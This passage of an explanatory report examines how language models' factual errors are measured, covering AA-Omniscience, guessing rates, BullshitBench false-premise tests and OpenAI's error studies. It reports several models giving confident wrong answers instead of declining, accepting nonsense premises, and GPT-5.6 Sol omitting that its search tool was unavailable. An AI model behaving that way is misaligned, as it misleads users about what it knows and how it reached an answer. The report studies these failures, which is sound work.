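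Artificial Analysis has published some of the questions and kept the rest private, which allows a check for contamination. A model trained on the public questions should score higher on them than on the private ones. Across 86 models, the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions. This is good evidence that training on the published set hasn't inflated the scores. It can't rule out every leak, because most developers run their models on their own servers and so receive the private questions during a test.

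The answer keys are less certain than other parts of the benchmark, because a program wrote the questions and another model grades the answers. In the 2025 version the grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Jackson and colleagues chose because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did. Short answers such as names and dates leave a grader little room to favor one company's models.

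### Do larger models decline less often?

In 2024, before any of these AA-Omniscience results, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* in *Nature*. They compared older and newer models from several families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography questions. The newer models, which were larger and had more post-training, gave more right answers, but they also tended to give plausible wrong answers where early models had often avoided the question.

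When a model avoided a question, that had warned people not to rely on it. The study also found that people checking the answers often overlooked errors on difficult questions. The models made mistakes on some easy questions too, so people could not safely rely on them even there. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, told Science Media Centre Spain that larger models did better on difficult tasks but became less reliable on simpler ones.

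Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They call these anecdotal, and a collection of failures can't show how often a model fails or whether it declines to answer less often than its predecessor.

Benchmarks from 2025 further support the warning. On SimpleQA Verified, the full GPT-5 had a guessing rate of 89%, compared with 28% for GPT-5 Mini and 36% for GPT-5 Nano. Gemini 2.5 Pro also guessed more often than the much smaller Flash Lite, and o3 attempted many PersonQA questions that o1 would have left unanswered. In each case, the stronger model could answer more questions correctly, but it was also more likely to give a wrong answer instead of declining when it lacked the right one.

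Anthropic's models did not fit the pattern even then. Claude Opus 4 is larger than Claude Sonnet 4, but it had a slightly lower guessing rate and gave more right answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Anthropic's models had the three lowest guessing rates in the first AA-Omniscience results, and that the small Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest.

By October 2026 the pattern looks even less like a general rule. Gemini 4 Carbon leads a difficult test of knowledge and rarely guesses wrongly, whereas Fable 5.1 has higher accuracy and a guessing rate of about 69%. Zhou and colleagues were right about the models they tested and about many released in the following year, but the later results suggest that the pattern came from how developers trained those models rather than from their size. Rewarding abstention in training worked on small models in published experiments and may explain Google's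 results, but these scores can't show what Google changed.

### Nonsense questions

BullshitBench tests whether a model rejects a false premise, which SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience don't. Its creator, Peter Gostev, wrote questions that sound professional but make no sense. One example from Ashita Orbis' *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"* is a request to explain "pyloric resonance frequency calibration" in databases, although "pyloric" refers to the lower end of the stomach. The current version has 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three language models grade each response as clear pushback (2 points), a partial challenge (1 point) or accepted nonsense (0 points).

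Arena, a website that ranks models, reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did far better on nonsense questions than any other company's models. According to AI Productivity, Grok 4.20 clearly pushed back on 64% to 67% of the questions, and GPT-5.4 on 48% with its reasoning turned off. With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.4 pushed back on 42%. A gap of six questions could be chance, but several other OpenAI models also tended to do worse with more reasoning. Reasoning may help a model find an interpretation that makes a nonsense question seem answerable.

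In May 2026, petergpt, in *BullshitBench v2*, the project's page on GitHub, added results for the chat version of GPT-5.5:

| Version of the test | Questions | Clear pushback | Partial challenge | Accepted nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 55 | 8 (15%) | 20 (36%) | 27 (49%) |
| v2 | 100 | 34 (34%) | 39 (39%) | 27 (27%) |

GPT-5.5 accepted nonsense almost twice as often on the v1 questions as on the v2 questions. Comparing an earlier model's v1 result with GPT-5.5's v2 result could have shown a large improvement that came entirely from the change in questions. GPT-5.5's 34% on v2 is lower than GPT-5.4's 48%, but this isn't good evidence that the error rate fell, because the chat version of a model can have different settings and training from the version that programmers use.

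The grading is debatable as well. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the method, describes a question about the "Fiduciary Intensity" of a company's board resolution. Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this is not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three graders gave the response 0 points. That score fits the benchmark's stated aims, which include not continuing confidently with an invalid assumption. But the label "Detection Rate" on some of the benchmark's charts is misleading, because Gemini did detect that the term was not a real one. The response would have been a fabrication if it had claimed that lawyers use the term.

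One of the three graders is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may favor responses written in the style of other Claude models. The final score is the average of the three grades, so this grader alone can raise it by at most 0.67 points out of 2. Small differences between models' scores mean little, however, because the graders agree only about 80% of the time.

All 100 questions are nonsense, so we can't tell whether Claude's high scores come only from recognizing nonsense or partly from a general tendency to object.

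### Errors in ordinary conversations

Benchmark questions are difficult by design, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. Some cover facts that few people ask ChatGPT about, such as the founding dates of Colombian towns. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Google's set of factual tests, the questions for models without search began as ones that reflected the interests of many users, and every answer is in Wikipedia. The researchers then kept only the questions that remained hard for models. An error rate on such a set is much higher than the rate for everything users ask.

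Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* also notes that Google created this benchmark and a Google model ranked first. The same was true of SimpleQA Verified. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also led on OpenAI's original SimpleQA, and Gemini models have led on AA-Omniscience, so their high scores don't depend only on tests that Google designed.

OpenAI has tried to measure errors under more normal conditions, with thousands of prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access looks for errors in the responses. Aigazine reports these results for three versions of GPT-5 with reasoning turned on:

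| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

A response usually contains many claims, so the share of responses with an error is several times the share of incorrect claims. Both shares are far below GPT-5's 44% on SimpleQA Verified. GPT-5.1 made more errors than GPT-5. Aigazine describes GPT-5.2 as reducing hallucinations by 30% to 40%, which is roughly its improvement over GPT-5.1. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, incorrect claims fell by 27% and responses with a major error fell by 21%.

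These are OpenAI's own figures from prompts it chose, and the grading model can miss errors or mark true claims as false. The comparison is still useful if those mistakes affect all three versions equally, but the difference between 1.1% and 0.8% is small enough for a few grading changes to matter.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on de-identified conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It measured how often new responses contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. This is a larger, more systematic version of putting Gary Smith's or Douglas Hofstadter's questions to a newer model. According to OpenAI, Astra made substantially fewer errors than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The improvement was largest when the models had little time to reason.

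OpenAI also gave both models tasks that would normally require a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. With maximum reasoning, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to omit this fact from its final message. A user who gets an answer without that warning may assume that the model looked it up.

OpenAI warns that error rates on the flagged conversations are much higher than in normal use. The comparison between the two models may also be biased, for the reason Ernest Davis gave when he objected to re-testing only a model's failures. If Sol made the flagged error in some of the conversations, the test would include Sol's known failures but none of Astra's. A fairer comparison would add conversations in which Astra's users had flagged errors, and test Sol on them too.
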